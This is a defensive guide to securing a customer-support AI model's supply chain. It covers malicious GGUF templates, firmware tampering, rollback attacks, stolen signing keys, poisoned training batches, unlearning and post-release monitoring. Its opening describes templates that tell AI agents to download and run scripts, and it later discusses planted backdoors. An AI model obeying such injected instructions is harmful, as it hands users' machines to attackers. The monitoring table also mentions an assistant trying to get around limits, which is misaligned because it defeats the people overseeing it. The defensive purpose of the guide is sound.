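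All five models used GGUF, a format that stores weights, settings and chat template in one file. In two of them, the publisher had added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the software loading the model does not read. These files went online on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates. On 26 November, the publisher replaced the templates with ones that added an instruction to start every answer with a command. A user who ran the command unpacked the program, which stole passwords and gave the attacker control of the computer. In the other three models, the template inserted a false instruction if the user's message contained the words "What is". The instruction was for any AI agent using the model to download and run a script.

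The support assistant's servers would have refused all five because the publishers aren't on the company's list of signers. A policy that accepted any valid signature would have given no protection, because a malicious publisher can sign files that contain a hidden program and sign them again after changing the template.

Recording a digest would have helped only partly. A company that downloaded one of the first two models on 24 November and pinned its digest would never have received the harmful template. But its copy already contained the Windows program, and every digest check would have passed. Digests are more useful for finding copies of a file that someone has already identified as bad. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, Cornelißen compared SHA-256 digests and found one of the files still on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

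Detecting the attack itself requires looking inside the file. An engineer can read the template, and a program can use the header to work out where the weights should end and check whether the file continues past that point. Attackers can't hide data after the weights in Safetensors, another common format, because its loader rejects files with extra data.

### Tampering below the model

A month earlier, the security company Eclypsium had published a report on attacks that don't alter the model's files. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, explains that a running model depends on the operating system, graphics drivers, memory controllers and firmware (software built into hardware). An attacker who controls one of these could change the weights in memory. In the report's example, a subtle change makes a coding model more likely to choose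 an unsafe software component. A similar change might make the support assistant slightly more likely to approve refunds.

A signature check wouldn't catch such an attacker changing the model in memory after loading. It would catch changes made to the files before loading, but only if the checking program still worked properly. An attacker who controls the operating system could make that program report a match whatever the files contain, so software can't reliably check the machine it runs on. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) argues that a compromise at this level makes the controls above it completely ineffective. Eclypsium sells protection for this layer, and its claim is slightly overstated, since a refund system on a separate machine would still enforce its own limits.

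Before sending the model to a server, the company can require the server to prove, through hardware attestation, which firmware and operating system it started with. The company can also hash the weights again while they are in the GPU's memory. An easier check is to send the same 200 questions to every server each night, with settings that make answers repeatable, and investigate any server that answers differently. This would miss a change that affects only rare requests, or one that affects every server equally.

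### Why an old signature can be dangerous

Suppose the engineers discovered in May that version 15, trained on March's batch, could reveal a customer's address, and they fixed the fault in the next version. Version 15 still has the release service's signature. If an attacker puts version 15 back on the servers in July, the signer is still correct, every digest matches and the attestations are genuine.

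*Security*, part of the documentation for The Update Framework, a widely used design for software updates, calls this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the server has already received, so the server never detects a newer version. A mix-and-match attack combines files from different dates. The framework's defense is that trust should expire unless someone renews it.

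The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four signed files that put this into practice. Each has an expiry date.

| File | What it contains | How the support assistant could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys trusted to sign the other files, and how many must sign each | Two of three managers sign it, with keys kept offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each approved file | It lists version 18 and, for a few weeks, version 17 as a fallback |
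| Snapshot | The version numbers of the targets files | It prevents anyone from combining lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The digest of the current snapshot | An automated job signs it again every day |

Each server stores the highest list number it has received. If it has already received list 40, it rejects list 31, which still includes version 15. A new server has no stored number, so it relies on the expiry date. If the timestamp expires after one day, an attacker can't get that server to accept anything older.

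To revoke version 15, the release manager signs a new list without it. Servers should fetch the list every hour and check that the version they are running is on it, since checking only at startup could leave a revoked model in service for weeks. If the list expires because the signing job has failed, running servers should carry on and raise an alarm but shouldn't load anything new.

These protections can fail without visible signs. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a 2022 flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements the framework. The program compared each new list's number with zero instead of the last number it had accepted, so the check always passed. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0. The support assistant's engineers can test for such faults by sending a server an old list and confirming that the server rejects it.

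### When someone steals a signing key

Suppose an engineer finds on 20 July that the release key signed something on 12 July that nobody can explain. The company should assume that a thief has the key and act in this order:

1. Stop all releases. Have two of the three managers sign a new root file that removes the stolen key and names a new one.
2. Confirm that every server has received the new root file. A server that was offline still trusts the thief.
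3. List everything the key has signed since it was last known to be safe. The thief can write any date into a signature, so use the transparency log or another independent record for the times.
4. Compare the files on every server with archived copies that the thief couldn't alter.
5. Sign the good versions again with the new key, working from the archive. Signing whatever is in storage could give the thief's model a fresh signature.

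The engineers also need to know how the thief got the key before they use the new one, or the thief may take that too.

Requiring two signatures on the targets file limits the damage from a stolen key, because one key isn't enough to approve a model. The daily timestamp key is the easiest to steal because an automated job uses it online. According to The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a thief who has it can launch a freeze attack for a short while. That might keep servers on version 17 for a few days, but it can't make them accept a new model. A thief with more of the keys could publish a list numbered one billion, which would make servers reject the company's real lists as outdated. The engineers would then have to reset the number that each server remembers.

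If an attacker takes over an account or job that signs through Sigstore, the company removes its identity from the policy and searches the log for everything signed with that identity.

### Tracing a bad batch through later versions

Suppose that in the support assistant's first year, cycle n used batch n to produce version n. After releasing version 9, the engineers discover that batch 4 contained 250 fake conversations. They search the registry for every version whose record includes batch 4's digest. Which versions they find depends on how they trained the model.

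With warm starts, every later version inherited what version 4 had learned, so all six versions from 4 to 9 are affected. Only version 4's record lists the batch, which means the engineers also have to follow the "previous version" field to find the others.

If they instead trained each version from the base model on the latest three batches, only versions 4, 5 and 6 used batch 4. But each batch also includes answers from the assistant's previous version, so batch 5 contains version 4's answers.

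| Version | Warm start | Base model and latest three batches | The same, if the batches include the assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clean | Clean (batches 1 to 3) | Clean |
| 4 | Affected | Affected (2 to 4) | Affected |
| 5 | Affected | Affected (3 to 5) | Affected |
| 6 | Affected | Affected (4 to 6) | Affected |
| 7 | Affected | Clean (5 to 7) | Exposed to answers from versions 4, 5 and 6 |
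| 8 | Affected | Clean (6 to 8) | Exposed to answers from versions 5, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | Affected | Clean (7 to 9) | Exposed to answers from versions 6, 7 and 8 |

Labels cause the same problem. If version 5 labeled the conversations in the next batch as "refund" or "complaint", the batch contains that version's mistakes even if customers wrote every word.

A model version can be exposed to a fault without inheriting it. If the fakes taught the assistant that a kettle was unsafe, version 4 probably repeated this to customers, and version 7 could learn it from those answers. If the fakes planted a backdoor with a rare trigger, ordinary conversations would seldom contain the trigger, so version 7 would be less likely to learn the backdoor. The engineers should test versions 7 to 9 for the specific fault instead of assuming that it was or wasn't passed on.

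They also need to add compressed models, adapters and synthetic data made with versions 4 to 6 to the list, and find the customers who received wrong answers. The company can identify those customers if every answer in the logs includes the digest of the version that produced it. Three months of service means about 600,000 conversations, so it would search those about the kettle first.

### Rolling back

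The quickest remedy is to return to a clean version. With warm starts, that means version 3, now six cycles old. It wasn't trained on data about the newest products, may give customers the old returns period, and may have faults that later versions fixed. It has to pass the current tests before customers use it again, and the company may need to send questions about recent products to staff.

The protections against old versions will also block version 3, as they should, and the release manager should leave them on. To restore version 3, the company can publish its weights as version 10, with a new approval and a place on a new list. The list number still goes up, and the servers need no exception. The record should show that the weights are old, so nobody mistakes version 10 for an improvement on version 9.

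If the company trains each version on only the latest three batches, it may not need to roll back. Version 9 never learned from batch 4, even indirectly, if the engineers kept the assistant's unchecked answers out of training.

### Retraining without the batch

For a lasting repair after warm starts, the engineers continue training version 3 on batches 5 to 9, a million conversations in total. They leave out any answers from versions 4 to 8 that staff have not checked. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that restarting from a checkpoint that was never trained on the bad data gives a verifiable guarantee, because the new model never sees that data. Testing the finished weights cannot give this guarantee.

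The guarantee covers only data that the engineers have identified. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm. If the engineers find 200 of the 250 fakes and delete only those, 50 remain, which is about the number at which the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo began to work reliably. They should leave out all of batch 4, or at least every conversation from the same source as the fakes. One method in those experiments removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples, so identifying some of them can still help.

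Some companies arrange their training so that removing data requires less retraining. *SoK* (2026) describes a method called SISA, which trains separate models on separate groups of data, as the voting defence against poisoning does. Removing a record then means retraining only one model. Using more groups reduces the retraining needed for each removal but leaves more models to train and maintain. If the company assigned conversations to ten groups at random, 250 fakes would almost certainly reach all ten. Grouping the data by source would confine them better.

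*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to remove records from a trained model. The program returns to the last checkpoint before the records appeared and repeats the rest of the training with blank entries in their place. To make this possible, a company has to log the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates during the original run, because it can't add them later. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate run of the same procedure in every bit.

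The saving depends on where the bad records are. If 250 fakes are shuffled into a set of 200,000 conversations, the first one appears, on average, at about position 797 (200,001 / 251), so the engineers would have to repeat 99.6% of the run. If they had trained on the least trusted source last, they could repeat only the end, although that order might give the source more influence on the finished model.

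### Removing a batch's influence from trained weights

Unlearning methods change the finished weights to avoid retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should apply only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. If retraining is too expensive, they suggest comparing the result with the strongest checkpoint from before the data came in, which here would be version 3.

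The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the bad examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to a model that summarises text, and estimates that this takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU for about 1,000 poisoned examples. The program tests the summaries every ten steps and restores the previous copy of the model if their quality falls below 95% of the original. These tests protect summary quality, but they don't measure whether the poison has gone.

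Training a model away from the attacker's answer can leave it giving a different wrong one. Suppose a news classifier has learned to label any article containing a trigger as sport. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "sport" and raises that of the other labels, so the trigger may now produce "business". *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this trigger shifting. The model would still pass a test that counted only false "sport" labels.

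Their own method takes clean texts, adds the suspected trigger to a copy of each, and trains the model to treat both copies alike. They tested it on five models, three datasets and three kinds of attack. In 30 of the 45 combinations, the repaired model's accuracy on text with the trigger was closer to a retrained model's than the best rival method could get. But the remaining damage was sometimes large. In one test with Mistral 7B and a trigger based on sentence structure, the repaired model labelled 46.8% of triggered articles correctly, while the retrained one labelled 78.5% correctly. All the models were classifiers, so the results don't show how well the method would repair a chatbot.

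Broader tests are discouraging too. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods using the full list of poisoned examples, which engineers rarely have. None undid every kind of attack on the image and language models tested, and the researchers concluded that the methods offered "limited benefit over retraining". *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

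Removal may also not last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. Retraining the support assistant next month could therefore bring back what this month's repair hid. Yoon and colleagues cite similar evidence that compressing the weights can undo unlearning.

Unlearning is therefore best used as a stopgap while the company retrains. The engineers should test the repaired model with the known trigger and look for any wrong answer, not only the one the attacker intended. They should then repeat the test after compressing the model and after a trial round of ordinary fine-tuning.

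### What to monitor after release

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may require monitoring across several interactions. The company should therefore total each customer's refunds over a month, as well as read single conversations. It also needs to decide beforehand which signs will stop the assistant automatically and which will only start an investigation.

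| What to monitor | Halt | Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The version on each server | A server runs a version that isn't on the current list | A server answers the nightly questions differently from the rest |
| Signing records | The release identity signed something nobody can explain | An expected entry is missing |
| Private details | One confirmed case of a customer seeing another's data | An unconfirmed report |
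| Refunds | More than 270 approvals on a day when 200 is normal | Several refunds to linked accounts |
| Actions | The assistant tries to get around a limit or switch off a check | Blocked actions double in a week |
| Quality | Wrong safety advice that staff confirm | More complaints, or more customers asking for a person |
| Incoming data | Proof that a batch used in the current version was poisoned | A sudden rise in one topic, mostly from new accounts |

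The refund limit is set above ordinary daily variation. With about 6,700 conversations a day and refunds in 3% of them, the daily total would usually stay within 28 of 200, so it is very unlikely to reach the limit of 270 by chance. The engineers should raise the limit for known busy periods such as the week after Christmas. Ten fraudulent refunds a day would not push the total to the limit, so it can't replace the refund system's own checks.

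Anyone on duty should be able to halt the assistant, but only the release manager should be able to restart it. After a halt, the servers switch to version 17 if the fault began with version 18. Version 17 could have the same fault if the cause is unknown, or if the engineers used a warm start and the fault may be older. In either case, customers should go to staff instead. The engineers should keep the halted version's weights and logs for the investigation. They should also practise the switch every few months, because an untested fallback may fail to load.
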